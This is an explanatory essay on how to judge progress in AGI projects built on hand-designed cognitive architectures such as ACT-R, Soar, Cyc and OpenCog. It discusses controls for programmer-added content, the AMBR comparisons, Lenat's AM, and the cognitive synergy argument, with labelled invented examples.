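# Evaluating AGI projects built on hand-designed cognitive architectures

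## Cognitive architectures and the AGI projects built on them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that can learn and perform the broad range of cognitive tasks that people can. Most of the money now spent on AGI goes into training very large neural networks. In an older approach, researchers try to design the mind directly. They decide which kinds of memory it should have, how it should reason and how it should learn, and then write a program with those parts, which they call a cognitive architecture.

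*Cognitive architectures* (Langley, Laird and Rogers, 2009) defines a cognitive architecture as whatever in an agent stays constant over time and across different kinds of task: its memories, the format of their contents, and the processes that use and change those contents. The contents themselves are not part of the architecture. The paper compares this with a building, whose architecture includes the rooms and the roof but not the furniture.

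Research on cognitive architectures grew out of a criticism made in 1973 by the computer scientist and psychologist Allen Newell. He argued that researchers would never explain the mind as a whole by studying one small question at a time, and that they should fit many findings into a single framework, then test and refine it. *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2016) estimated that there were around three hundred such frameworks, at least a third of them active, and surveyed 84.

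### A letter sum, step by step

ACT-R is an architecture that began as a theory of human memory. *Modeling paradigms in ACT-R*, by Taatgen, Lebiere and Anderson, explains it using the problem "D + 3 = ?", where the answer is the letter three places after D. People who are new to such problems count through the alphabet, so they take longer when the number is larger. With practice they remember the answer, and the size of the number no longer affects how long they take. An ACT-R model of the task has to reproduce both stages.

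ACT-R has separate modules for vision, movement, goals and memory. Each communicates through a buffer, which holds one item at a time. Together, the buffers make up working memory, the short-term store that guides each decision. When the sum appears, the visual module first puts the letter and the number into working memory, and the goal buffer holds an incomplete fact, D + 3 with the answer unknown.

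Long-term memory has two parts. Declarative memory contains facts, such as that E follows D. Procedural memory contains if-then rules, and a rule can apply when its "if" part matches what is in the buffers. Suppose two rules match here, one that requests a stored answer from declarative memory and one that starts counting.

ACT-R 5.0, the version that Taatgen and his co-authors describe, chooses between them by giving each rule a utility, U = PG − C. P is the estimated chance that the rule leads to success, G is the value of the goal and C is the expected time the rule will take. As an invented example, let G be 20. Counting nearly always works but is slow, so with P = 0.95 and C = 4 it scores 15. Recall is quick but a beginner has little to recall, so with P = 0.5 and C = 1 it scores 9. The model therefore usually chooses counting, although random noise in the scores sometimes makes it choose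 recall. When it counts, it steps through the letters E, F and G, and answers G.

Learning happens as a side effect. The completed goal, "D + 3 = G", goes into declarative memory as a new fact, and how easily the model can retrieve it later depends on the fact's activation. The part of activation that reflects past use is

B = ln(t₁^−d + t₂^−d + … + tₙ^−d),

where each t is the time since one use of the fact and d, the rate of decay, is normally 0.5. A single use 100 seconds ago gives a sum of 0.1 inside the brackets. Add uses 25 and 4 seconds ago and the sum is 0.8. Retrieval time falls in proportion as that sum rises, so the practised fact comes back eight times as fast, other things being equal. Successful recall also raises the estimate of P for the recall rule. At P = 0.9 its utility is 17, and it now beats counting.

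The same mechanism can also cause mistakes, because ACT-R can retrieve a fact that only resembles the one requested. For example, a model looking for D + 3 may retrieve "B + 3 = E" and answer E instead of G.

Soar, the other architecture with a comparably long history, would handle the sum differently. Its unit of decision is the operator, an action that some rules propose, others evaluate and others carry out. Laird (2022) explains in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* that an agent reaches an impasse when its rules don't determine what to do next. Soar then opens a subproblem in which the agent can plan, search its memories or work through smaller steps. An agent that had selected "solve D + 3" but had no rule for the answer would count inside such a subproblem. Soar then traces which facts the result depended on and turns them into a new rule, a process called chunking.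 The next time, that rule supplies G without an impasse.

Soar can use a new rule after one learning episode, whereas ACT-R must create a new rule several times before it displaces the old ones. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) reports that when researchers wanted Soar to match the way people acquire skills, they had to modify it to need repetition too.

### Architecture, programmed content and learned content

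The letter G on the screen has three sources. The buffers, the utility formula and the activation formula belong to the architecture and would be the same for any other task. The order of the alphabet and the rules for counting are programmed content. The stored fact "D + 3 = G" is learned content, which the system acquired by doing the task. An observer who sees only correct answers cannot tell how much each source contributed.

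Real systems mix fixed mechanisms, hand-written knowledge and learned knowledge in very different proportions. Ritter, Tehranchi and Oury (2019) describe an ACT-R model that drives a simulated car. Dario Salvucci wrote its knowledge of lanes, turns and other cars and added it to ACT-R's fixed mechanisms. TacAir-Soar, a simulated fighter pilot from the 1990s, runs on more than 8,000 rules, and Laird calls it and its helicopter counterpart the largest Soar systems ever built. Rosie, a later Soar agent, has learned more than 60 games and puzzles from a human teacher's instructions in restricted English, but Laird adds that Soar agents do not learn new tasks without the kind of procedures and facts already built into Rosie.

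What counts as part of an architecture can also vary. Laird notes in his comparison that many ACT-R agents include extra modules made for one task, such as additional buffers for language processing. In many cases, Kotseruba and Tsotsos could not tell from published descriptions whether a capability came from the architecture or from custom work for one application, so they credited the architecture with everything its agents had done. Their survey is therefore a fair guide to what people have built with each system, but a much weaker guide to what the designs themselves contribute.

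Anderson (1996), writing about ACT-R, held that the power of human cognition depends on how much knowledge a mind has encoded and how effectively it uses that knowledge. If he was right, a mediocre architecture with many rules may look more intelligent than a well-designed one with almost nothing in its memories.

### What a trained network does differently

People also design the structure of a large trained network, deciding how many layers it has, how the layers connect, and how training adjusts the weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection. But they don't assign one part to remembering events and another to planning. Any division of labour inside the network arises during training, and its knowledge is spread across the weights, often billions of them. A Soar programmer can look up the rule behind a decision, while a network's developer has to infer something comparable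 from experiments on the weights.

"Hand-designed" describes where a system's structure came from. Such a system may still learn and use numbers. ACT-R, for example, attaches numerical scores to its facts and rules. CLARION, one of the architectures in *Progress and Challenges in Research on Cognitive Architectures* (Langley, 2017), combines if-then rules with neural networks.

Kotseruba and Tsotsos left deep learning out of their survey because, in 2016, it mostly solved separate practical problems and offered no unified framework. That reason is much weaker now that one language model can translate, write programs and answer questions on most subjects. Trained networks have become the obvious rivals to any architecture meant to be general. Some architecture researchers have also started to use them as components. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025)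 attaches a language model to a Soar agent to interpret language and supply common sense.

### The projects

**Soar** dates from the early 1980s. John Laird of the University of Michigan, one of its original designers, still leads the work. The project aims to build general AI agents with abilities approaching those of people. The group presented papers at the 2025 AGI conference, and the code is public under a BSD licence.

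**ACT-R**, developed by John Anderson and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, descends from a 1973 memory model. Its main purpose is to explain human cognition. The software is free to download.

Douglas Lenat began **Cyc** in 1984 to try to give a computer common sense by entering it by hand as facts and rules in formal logic. Cycorp, a company in Texas, develops it and keeps the full system private. Kotseruba and Tsotsos describe Cyc as a knowledge base without any claims about general intelligence, but note that others have presented it as an AGI architecture.

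**OpenCog** is an open-source project that Ben Goertzel and his collaborators launched in 2008 to build human-level AGI, following a design called CogPrime. Its reasoning and learning programs all work on one shared store of knowledge. This design is based on the cognitive synergy hypothesis, which is that general intelligence depends on components that achieve much more together than separately. Its successor, **Hyperon**, is an open-source rebuild with its own programming language. SingularityNET, an organisation Goertzel helped found, supports the work.

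**NARS** (Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System) is Pei Wang's project at Temple University. Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt while working with insufficient knowledge and resources, so he aims for a system that can cope with new problems rather than one that reproduces a list of human skills. Open-source versions exist.

**Aigo** is a closed-source system from Peter Voss's company Aigo.ai, which says it is working towards human-level AGI with a system that learns concepts continuously from small amounts of data. The company has also sold conversational assistants to businesses.

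Kotseruba and Tsotsos name ACT-R among the few architectures that explicitly pursue AGI, but Laird says its primary goal is to model human behaviour. Laird's description fits how researchers use it. According to Drexel University's *Java ACT-R*, a version of the software for building models, researchers typically compare a model's behaviour with people's to show that the theory is psychologically valid.

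One such comparison used a simulated sugar factory, in which people had to keep output at nine tons a day by choosing the size of the workforce. Taatgen and his co-authors report that participants made 8 on-target decisions in their first 40 trials and 15 in the next 40. The ACT-R model made 9 and then 14. A program that scored much higher would have been a worse model of people, even though it ran the factory better. By the same logic, the slip from D + 3 to E counts in ACT-R's favour if people make it too.

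Many architectures have aims of this kind and were never presented as steps toward AGI. EPIC, for example, models how quickly people perform several tasks at once, and Langley notes that it includes no processes for problem solving or learning. It would be unfair to mark such a system down for lacking general intelligence, and wrong to treat a close fit to reaction times as evidence that general intelligence is near.

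### How developers judge a trained model

To evaluate a network with one job, such as reading handwritten digits, developers usually begin by fixing the task and the score, say the percentage of digits read correctly. They train the network on one collection of images and measure it on a held-out test, made up of images that neither the network nor the developers have seen. Otherwise a high score might only mean that the network had memorised the answers, or that the developers had adjusted it to suit them.

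They also need a baseline, a simpler or rival system run on the same test. A score of 97% is less impressive if a crude program that looks for the most similar stored image gets 96%.

Another experiment, ablation, shows which parts of a system contribute to its performance. The developers remove or disable one part, run the test again and compare the results. If they switched off every form of learning in the letter-sum model, it would still reach G by counting, but it would never get faster with practice. This would show that learning improves the model's speed on this task but not its correctness.

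This procedure is poorly suited to an architecture for general intelligence. Such an architecture has no single job, so somebody must choose the tasks, and whoever programs its content may do so with the test in mind. If half the design is missing, nobody knows what score to expect. There is also no agreed way to compare the designs on paper. In *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence*, de los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib (2026) state that no formal framework currently does this. They propose a mathematical one, which so far describes how architectures are organised, and they leave the measurement of working agents for later.

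Many judgements of progress come from the people who built the system, and Laird's account of Soar is an unusually candid example. He rates it on 15 capabilities, giving eight a "yes", five a "partial" and two a "no". Newell had rated Soar on nine of the same capabilities in 1990, and six of those ratings are unchanged. Language and acting within a social community rose from "no" to "partial", while learning fell from "yes" to "partial", which Laird attributes to his own stricter standard.

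Three decades of work on Soar produced new memories, new forms of learning and agents such as Rosie, but hardly any of it shows in those nine ratings. The checklist may be too coarse to register real advances, or the advances may not have brought general intelligence much closer. The ratings don't show which explanation is right. Laird suspects that showing a capability on a few tasks proves little about its breadth, and writes that after 40 years "it feels like there are essential elements that are still missing". Evaluators would have even less evidence about a project whose leader was less candid. It remains unclear what observation would distinguish a project that is advancing from one that is not.

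## Separating the architecture from what its programmers added

A new ability is the clearest sign that a project is advancing, but in a hand-designed system it may have come from either a better design or extra programming.

Researchers from several architecture projects, including Laird and Goertzel, discussed this problem at a workshop in Michigan in 2008. *Claims and Challenges in Evaluating Human-Level Intelligent Systems* (2009), by Laird, Wray and colleagues, summarises the discussion. They explain that part of the difficulty is that an architecture's components work together. Suppose a simulated pilot breaks off an attack because it is low on fuel. Its perception reads the gauge, its memory supplies the distance to base, a rule compares the two, and a decision process chooses to turn back. The good decision depends on all of these, so it is little evidence of the quality of any one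 of them.

Cognitive architectures make the problem worse because programmers often build abilities such as planning and language out of knowledge rather than as separate parts of the program. This knowledge runs on the same few memories and decision processes as everything else. A Soar agent may therefore plan well mainly because somebody wrote good planning rules. Laird and his co-authors warn that an agent's performance may reflect "clever engineering of the content" more than the properties of the underlying system.

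Lebiere, Gonzalez and Warwick point out in *A Comparative Approach to Understanding General Intelligence* that many different computational mechanisms can carry out the same algorithm. Even a very good result therefore does not show which architecture is right. A working demonstration shows that an architecture can support the behaviour given enough programming, which is also true of an ordinary programming language.

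Knowing whether a result came mainly from the architecture or from what its programmers added helps predict how much programming the next task will need. The next task should need less if the architecture produced most of the result, but may need as much as the last one if the programmers did. Programmed content need not count against a system. An adult who does well in a new job also arrives with years of schooling, and if Anderson is right that intelligence depends largely on knowledge, a project that has encoded a great deal of it has gained something valuable.

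### Four architectures in one control tower

In 2000, the US Air Force Research Laboratory launched one of the few direct comparisons between architectures, the Agent-Based Modeling and Behavior Representation (AMBR) project, because it wanted more realistic simulated people for military exercises. *Modeling Human Behavior With Integrated Cognitive Architectures* (Gluck, Pew and Young, 2005) describes the project. A contractor, BBN Technologies, designed the experiments and collected data from people. Four teams then tried to build models that reproduced what the people had done.

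Carnegie Mellon's team used ACT-R. George Mason University and the company Soar Technology used EPIC-Soar, which joins Soar to the parts of EPIC that model perception and movement. CHI Systems used COGNET/iGEN, and a group inside the Air Force laboratory used D-COG.

In the first experiment, each person or model played an air traffic controller handling aircraft that entered and left a patch of airspace. The aircraft could not collide, but delays incurred penalty points, and new messages kept interrupting the controller's work. Sixteen people did the task at three levels of demand. One version of the display showed only text messages, and in the other the aircraft also changed colour. According to *Cross-Validation of Indicators of Cognitive Workload* (Marshall and Bartels, 2005), people performed worse, responded more slowly and reported more effort with the text display, especially when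 demand was high. All four models showed the same trends.

That was a success for the modellers, but it did little to separate the architectures. Gluck and Young (2001), in *The AMBR Model Comparison Project*, note that the four models handled multitasking differently, but all approximated the human averages. BBN had also already given the teams the human results they were trying to match. Matching scores could hide differences in method, too. An expert panel complained that nobody had recorded eye movements, which would have helped show what strategies people used. When Marshall and Bartels repeated the task with eye tracking, they found evidence that people looked at the screen differently depending on the display and the level of demand.

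A later round added learning. Controllers now also had to accept or refuse requests to change altitude, and work out the correct policy from feedback. Each request had three properties, each with two possible values: the aircraft's size, its remaining fuel and the turbulence around it. For some participants, a single property determined the answer. Others faced a rule with exceptions, or no rule at all, so they had to memorise the cases. Gluck and Pew's *The AMBR Model Comparison Project: Round III* describes a design with 90 people in nine conditions. The modellers received the learning data while they were still building their models, so the organisers expected a fairly good fit. But the organisers withheld the human results from a final transfer test, so that the models would have to predict results their builders had not seen.

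Even a correct prediction on that test would have had several possible causes. The EPIC-Soar team reused its air traffic model from the earlier round and added an existing Soar model of how people learn concepts. Such reuse is sensible, and being able to do it is a point in Soar's favour, but it means that years of earlier modelling went into the result. The teams also improved their architectures during the project. Gluck, Pew and Young count this as a benefit, but the changes make it harder to say which version of a design a result supports.

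Laird and his co-authors say one lesson of AMBR was that controlling for the content each team brings is both important and difficult. They thought it was infeasible at the time to compare architectures empirically, beyond comparing particular models on a single kind of task. Lebiere and his co-authors, who had direct experience of AMBR and similar projects, are more critical of past comparisons in general. They say some tasks took so much work to model that a good match mostly reflected the details of the task and the "cleverness and diligence" of the modellers.

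### AM, the program that rediscovered arithmetic

Before he began Cyc, Lenat wrote a program called AM for his doctoral thesis. It explored mathematics by inventing concepts and looking for interesting facts about them. Lenat's *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (1977) reports that AM started with about a hundred sparse entries on concepts from elementary set theory, such as the union of two sets, and 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. AM kept a queue of small jobs, each with reasons for doing it. For example, a job might be to find a generalisation of prime numbers because primes had turned out to be useful. AM worked on the most promising job, using its heuristics to fill in concepts, define new ones and suggest more jobs.

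Lenat wrote that within an hour AM rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts, including the natural numbers and arithmetic. It also arrived at theorems such as unique factorisation, the fact that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way. If a program can get from sets to number theory using a few hundred general rules of thumb, those rules seem to be a large part of what a mathematician does.

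Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM: a case study in AI methodology*, questioned whether readers could tell what had produced AM's discoveries. They searched the published account for places where it did not explain how the program could work as described. They argued that AM's techniques remained obscure despite its impressive performance, and that other researchers can build little on large programs whose theory nobody has clearly stated.

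In his reply, Lenat conceded that his thesis set out 243 rules but the program had only about 150, because he had combined some groups of rules into single pieces of code, a few of them very big. He had also left conditions out of the printed rules to avoid repetition. He maintained that the overall control scheme was as he had reported it, and that the complexity lay in the rules. But a rule that takes one line in English may stand for a large block of code, and a reader can't tell how much of the programmer's judgement went into it. Lenat strongly agreed with his critics' call for better reporting, though he wished they had picked another program to dissect.

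Lenat's own explanation of AM's success changed. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown recall that AM's success had seemed to come from its heuristics, and that it had apparently stalled because it could not find powerful new heuristics for the fields it had opened up. They came to put much more weight on the programming language, Lisp. AM stored its concepts as short Lisp functions and made new concepts by altering old ones. In Lisp, a small alteration to a mathematical definition often produces another meaningful definition.

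A function can test whether two lists are identical by comparing their first items, then applying itself to the rest of each list until the lists run out. Without the step that compares the items, the function tests only whether both lists run out at the same point, and so whether they have the same length. This one crude deletion turns a test of whether lists are identical into something very close to the concept of number.

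Nobody programmed the concept of number into AM, but the language used to represent its concepts made number easy to find by chance. Programmers can therefore add content through their choice of representation, and an evaluator who only counts facts and rules will miss it. When Lenat turned to other subjects with Eurisko, AM's successor, he had to design a new language in which small changes would again tend to produce sensible results. AM's discoveries were real, but they are much weaker evidence for general-purpose heuristics than they first appeared.

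### Modules with flattering names

Readers of Lenat's thesis could at least examine the program's rules. The public description of an architecture is often mostly a diagram with boxes labelled "reasoning", "attention" or "self-model", and people can come to believe from the labels that the system has those abilities.

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) criticized naming parts of a program after the abilities they are meant to implement. A programmer who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND, he argued, assumes what still has to be proved, and is the person most likely to be misled by the name. He suggested calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it implemented some part of understanding. He called such labels "wishful mnemonics", a phrase that the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell later used for a common fallacy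 in AI research, as *wishful mnemonics* (2023) recounts.

The same test works on stored knowledge. *Truly Part of You*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, repeats McDermott's example of a program containing the statement that happiness is a state of mind. Replacing "state of mind" with the symbol G1073 leaves the word "happiness" linked to a meaningless code. The program behaves as it did before, but it no longer seems to contain any knowledge about happiness.

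A program's behaviour justifies some labels better than others. If someone renamed ACT-R's declarative memory G0034, the activation formula would still make facts quicker to retrieve after practice and slower after a delay, and researchers could still compare those times with people's. The name "memory" therefore summarises behaviour that can be checked. If a box called "creativity" had no such behaviour behind it, renaming it would remove the only reason to associate it with creativity. As late as 2009, Lebiere and his co-authors complained that modellers reduced notions such as "working memory" and "situation awareness" to simple mechanisms without serious theoretical thought.

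### How a project comes to rely on its programmers

Programmers can end up solving problems the system was meant to solve, even when no one is being dishonest. In *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, Voss and Jovanović (2023) describe what they call the Narrow AI Trap. Voss runs Aigo.ai, so he writes as someone trying to build AGI under commercial pressure.

A system's performance can reflect external intelligence, which belongs to the programmer, or internal intelligence, the system's own ability to learn and adapt. For example, a team might have six weeks to prepare a demonstration of an assistant that keeps misreading dates. The team could improve the way the assistant learns, so that a few corrections would teach it any date format, but this might take a year and might not work. Alternatively, a programmer could write a rule for dates within days, which would raise the score. After fifty such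 repairs, the demonstration would be excellent, but the assistant would learn no better than before.

Voss and Jovanović blame the pressure to show as much progress as possible in the shortest time. Companies need impressive demonstrations to raise money, and academics need publications. The explanation is plausible, and AM and AMBR both show how much skilled programming can go into a result, but Voss and Jovanović do not measure how often projects fall into the trap. Their remedy is careful discipline, which outsiders cannot observe.

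A project can cite the trap as a reason not to chase benchmark scores. A team can also write special rules for its own demonstration as easily as for somebody else's benchmark, so the trap is equally a reason to distrust demonstrations, including those of Voss's company, unless the project discloses how its programmers prepared for them.

### Controls

Experimenters can ablate a system's knowledge as well as its components. Suppose an agent solves 80 puzzles out of 100. With learning switched off, it solves 76. With learning on but its puzzle-specific rules removed, it solves 15. The agent relied much more on the rules than on learning, at least on these puzzles.

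Component ablation is easy to misread, however, because programmers write the content to suit the components. Disabling ACT-R's declarative memory would cause every rule that retrieves a stored fact to fail, and the score would collapse. This would show that the rules need some memory, but a plain lookup table might work just as well. A more informative experiment would replace the memory with a lookup table, give the programmers time to adjust the rules, and then compare scores. Only the remaining difference would be evidence for ACT-R's particular design.

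Giving rival systems equal prior knowledge is harder. Laird and his co-authors observe that it is usually easy to compare one architecture with and without a given piece of knowledge, but that different architectures represent knowledge differently. One rule in Soar might correspond to a stored fact and two rules in ACT-R, so two systems with the same number of entries could hold different amounts of knowledge. Organisers could at least give every team the same written task description and the same number of hours. They could also assign several programmers to each architecture, so that one gifted person doesn't decide the result. A team that had built a library of models in earlier years would still have an advantage.

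Lebiere and his co-authors tried to reduce the problem by choosing a task that needs little specialist knowledge, which leaves less for a modeller to program in. In their comparison, a model had to keep a single quantity, such as the water in a tank, within a target range while outside flows raised and lowered it. Teams could tune their models on training conditions for which they had human data. The organisers then ran each finished program unaltered under new conditions that they had chosen. This blind transfer stops a team from patching its model after seeing the answers, although a good modeller may still guess what sort of conditions are coming.

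The comparison also required each team to explain in writing how its model worked, since the organisers regarded a good fit as only a minimum standard. Better statistics, such as likelihood, would also help. Likelihood is the probability a model assigns to the responses people actually gave. Researchers can combine it with a penalty for every adjustable setting, so that a model gains less from being flexible enough to fit anything. Stocco, Mitsopoulos and colleagues (2024) report that architecture researchers still rarely use likelihood to validate and compare their models.

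Projects could use another control without a rival or an outside organiser, by recording the work that each new task requires. Laird and his co-authors note that evaluators usually measure only behaviour, even though a general system is supposed to need less re-engineering as it takes on new tasks. They suggest reversing the usual experiment by fixing a level of performance and measuring how much knowledge and training the system needs to reach it. Their term for the extra knowledge, training or re-engineering that a new task requires is "incrementality", which they credit to a 2007 paper by Wray and Lebiere.

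A useful record would cover every change people made, including changes to the architecture and to the way it represents knowledge, which was the source of AM's hidden help. It would also list the older content the system reused, the hours spent on failed attempts, and any language model in the system, because such a model brings in knowledge that nobody on the project wrote. The AI researcher François Chollet has proposed a formal correction for built-in knowledge, but outsiders would learn far more from even a simple log than from a score.

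### Four hundred rules against ten

Suppose two projects give their systems the same new task, planning delivery routes for a small fleet of vans. Both systems reach 80% on the same held-out test, but System A needed 400 new rules and System B needed 10. These figures are invented.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the test | 80% | 80% |
| New rules | 400 | 10 |
| Lines of code in the new rules | 2,000 | 900 |
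| Programmers' hours | 100 | 70 |
| Rules in place beforehand | 600 | 6,000 |

Extending A took 40 times as many new rules as extending B. But B's rules average 90 lines each and A's average 5, so A needed only about 2.2 times as many lines of code, and only 1.4 times as many programmer hours. B required less new work on every measure, which the test score alone would not have shown. It is fair to conclude that people had less to add to B, given each system's starting point.

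B may have needed fewer new rules than A because it has a better architecture, or because it had learned more from earlier tasks. Its programmers may also have spent the previous year on bus timetables, so that many of its 6,000 rules already dealt with vehicles, roads and delays. On a task unlike anything it had done before, such as explaining a contract, B might need as many new rules as A.

It would help to repeat the exercise on more tasks that outsiders choose. If A then took 60 hours and 30 hours while B took 70 each time, A's total over the three tasks would be 190 hours and B's would be 210. A took longer than B on the first task, but extending it would be taking less time with each task, as one would hope of a system that builds on what it has. A's programmers may also have become quicker with practice, which could be tested by giving the next task to people who have never worked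 on A.

To show that B needed so few new rules because of its architecture, someone would have to remove the relevant older rules and have programmers prepare it for the van task again. If B still needed only a few short rules, the likely explanation would be the architecture or something B had learned for itself. If it now needed 380, the library of older rules was the main reason it had needed so few before. The library would still be valuable, but a rival could get much of the same benefit by translating it into a different architecture.

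## Whether an unfinished architecture can show partial progress

Systems A and B could both plan van routes, so an evaluator had two working systems to compare. An architecture with half its parts missing may not be able to plan a route at all. Its developers can reply that poor results from an unfinished system are no evidence against the design. If they are right, outsiders may have to wait many years before they can judge the project.

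### The argument from cognitive synergy

Goertzel and Wigmore's *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* (2011) gives a detailed version of this reply, based partly on their work on OpenCog. They argue that researchers can easily name tests for a finished human-level AGI, such as passing a university course on the same terms as a human student, but that it is much harder to find a test that would show a system is a quarter or half of the way there.

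Many tests of partial progress toward AGI have been proposed. In the coffee test, named after the computer engineer Steve Wozniak, a robot enters an ordinary American house, finds the coffee and the machine, and works out how to use them. Other tests involve answering questions about a story or learning an unfamiliar video game by playing it. Goertzel and Wigmore observe that some researchers think only a system well on the way to AGI could pass such a test, while others expect a narrow program built for that one test to pass. The only way to find out would be for many people to work hard for a long time on passing the tests.

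Their explanation begins with cognitive synergy, the hypothesis behind OpenCog's design. Suppose human-level AGI needs ten components. A system with all ten would have human-level intelligence, one with eight would be badly impaired, and one with six or seven could hardly do anything. They add that nobody has drawn up such a list, and that different designs may need different parts. The argument depends on ability not rising in proportion to the number of finished components.

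Intermediate tests could still be useful if the only assumption were synergy. A system with six of its ten components might be feeble and still beat every simpler program, and that lead would be a sign of progress. Goertzel and Wigmore therefore add a stronger assumption, which they call tricky cognitive synergy. They suppose that for any given task, some program much simpler than the six components does much better. They find this plausible because a component that has to work with nine others may be more complicated, and harder to build, than one that works alone. In OpenCog, fitting a process tightly to the others tended to take more work than preparing a similar process to run separately.

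If both assumptions hold, some narrow program will beat the unfinished AGI on any test of partial progress. Goertzel and Wigmore conclude that developers "shouldn't worry all that much about producing compelling intermediary results". Two-thirds of an AGI system, like two-thirds of a human brain, may not be much use, so weak results don't necessarily mean that a project is on the wrong path.

They also write that they have proved nothing and would celebrate if anyone found a convincing measure of partial progress. Goertzel kept looking for one, and in 2012 he helped write a roadmap of tests for the field.

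The argument has a gap, because a different narrow program may win each task. A coffee-making program can't answer questions about a story, so in a test that combined many tasks, the AGI's rival would have to do them all. In the discussion below the essay, Goertzel answered that a developer could bundle many specialised programs, and the bundle would win until the AGI was rather advanced. But he agreed that a wide variety of tasks, kept secret from every developer, might defeat the bundle. He predicted that most AGI programs would do very poorly on such a test until they reached a critical level of completeness, then make a large jump, and then improve steadily.

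The comparison with the brain gives the argument only partial support. Tom Michael, a reader who worked in neuropsychological assessment, commented that damage to many different areas can impair working memory, which suggests those areas depend on one another. But he added that researchers can separate planning and self-control into many distinct parts by studying people with localised injuries. A damaged brain can evidently retain abilities worth measuring. Goertzel replied that AGI systems should be easier to study than people, since researchers can look inside them, make small changes and observe the effects.

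### Testing components in combination

A project could use changes during development to test the synergy hypothesis long before its system is finished. For example, it could run the system and a bundle of narrow programs on the same fixed set of varied tasks.

| Components in place | Project's system | Narrow rival |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4% | 60% |
| 8 | 15% | 60% |
| 10 | 85% | 60% |

With eight of its ten components, the system still scores 45 points below its rival. An outsider who looked only at these scores would reasonably but wrongly back the rival.

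Suppose the seventh component is a memory for past events and the eighth is a planner. The developers can add each one separately to the six-component system, and then add both.

| Version | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Six components | 4% | |
| Six and the memory | 6% | 2 |
| Six and the planner | 7% | 3 |
| Six, the memory and the planner | 15% | 11 |

The separate gains add up to 5 points, but the two components together gain 11. The difference is the interaction between them:

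interaction = both − memory only − planner only + neither = 15 − 6 − 7 + 4 = 6 points.

The system with both the memory and the planner scores 15%, which is more than their separate effects would give, whether added or multiplied. The memory alone multiplies the score by 1.5 and the planner alone by 1.75, so multiplying their effects would give 10.5%.

The project would therefore have evidence of synergy even while it performed far worse than the narrow programs. The evidence would be stronger if the developers had named the pair in advance and explained why it should work well. For example, a planner that remembers failed plans can avoid repeating them. If no combination gained more than its parts did separately, the hypothesis would be doubtful for this design, at least on these tasks.

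The experiment is practical for a small architecture. With eight components, the developers would test the full system, the system without each component, and the system without each of the 28 possible pairs, which makes 37 versions. They would need many tasks for each version, however. If each of the four versions in the table took a separate set of 100 pass-or-fail tasks, chance alone would typically shift the estimated interaction by about 5 points, nearly as much as the effect itself. With 1,000 tasks each, the typical shift would be about 1.7 points.

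If every version scored zero, the developers would learn nothing from the test and would need easier tasks or a finer measure, such as how far the system gets before it fails. They might object that synergy appears only when the tenth component is added. That is possible, but it is a more extreme claim than the one in Goertzel and Wigmore's illustration, where a system with eight components is impaired rather than useless.

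An interaction is also easy to produce without any progress towards general intelligence. A camera and image-recognition software can identify a face together, but neither can do it alone. Most ordinary programs contain parts that depend on each other in this way. The developers should therefore replace their planner with a crude one, just as a lookup table could stand in for ACT-R's memory, and repeat the experiment to see whether the 11-point gain shrinks.

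### Measuring when a component is stuck

Test scores show only the final result of cooperation. Goertzel (2017), in *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy*, proposed a measure that looks at the processes themselves. A process is stuck when it sees no promising step towards the system's goals. To put a number on this, Goertzel considers each feature of a future situation that the process might try to bring about, and multiplies four quantities:

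confidence = g × c₁ × e × c₂.

The value g is how strongly a feature is associated with achieving the goals, and e is the estimated probability that the process can bring the feature about with its available resources. The values c₁ and c₂ are the confidence in those two estimates. The process multiplies all four values for each feature and selects the feature with the highest product. That product is its overall confidence, and its stuckness is 1 minus the product. If the best available option has g = 0.9, c₁ = 0.8, e = 0.5 and c₂ = 0.8, overall confidence is about 0.29 and stuckness is about 0.71.

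By this definition, two processes have synergy if there are many situations in which exactly one is stuck. Goertzel bases an index on how often such situations occur, and extends it to three processes by counting situations in which all but one are stuck.

The index measures how well the processes complement each other, which isn't quite the same as how much they help each other. A chess program and a translation program combined in one system would score well because each can proceed where the other is stuck, even though neither would improve the other.

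In another part of his paper, Goertzel conjectures that synergy requires processes that work differently but can translate each other's partial results with little computation. Switching to a second process and back should then often take much less computation than continuing with the first. In his example, a system believes that Bob is nice and needs to conclude that Bob is helpful. Suppose logical inference alone would take 100 seconds. If translating the problem for an evolutionary learning process takes 5 seconds, solving it there takes 20 and translating the answer back takes 5, switching saves 70 seconds.

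A project could record the resources it saves through synergy before its system is finished and without comparing it to a rival. Goertzel offers the formal definition of synergy as a step towards evaluating the synergy in actual designs. However, the link between synergy and lower resource use was a conjecture, and *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) still presents it as a proposal.

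### Weak results from sound and hopeless projects

Without measurements of this kind, the synergy argument can be used to excuse weak results from a hopeless project as well as a sound one. If both kinds of project are equally likely to have weak results at this stage, a funder who gives a project a 10% chance of being on the right path should still give it 10% after seeing weak results. Goertzel and Wigmore's argument may be a reason not to lower that estimate, but it doesn't justify raising it.

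A prediction would be more useful if hopeless projects usually failed it. Suppose half of sound projects would show a large interaction that they had named in advance, but only 5% of hopeless ones would. A success would raise the funder's estimate of the chance that the project is sound from 10% to about 53%, and a failure would lower it to about 6%. These figures are invented, but if a success counts in a project's favor, a failure has to count against it.

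Voss and Jovanović make a stronger claim than Goertzel and Wigmore. They write that early AGI systems will "by definition" do very poorly on existing narrow benchmarks and on high-level IQ and professional admission tests. They also argue that improving benchmark scores diverts effort from more fundamental problems, because people prefer to work on what they already know how to improve.

The definition of AGI does not imply that early versions will score badly on tests. A partial system's scores depend on which abilities its developers build first and how those abilities interact. For example, a system that can already learn a little from reading might do quite well on some existing tests.

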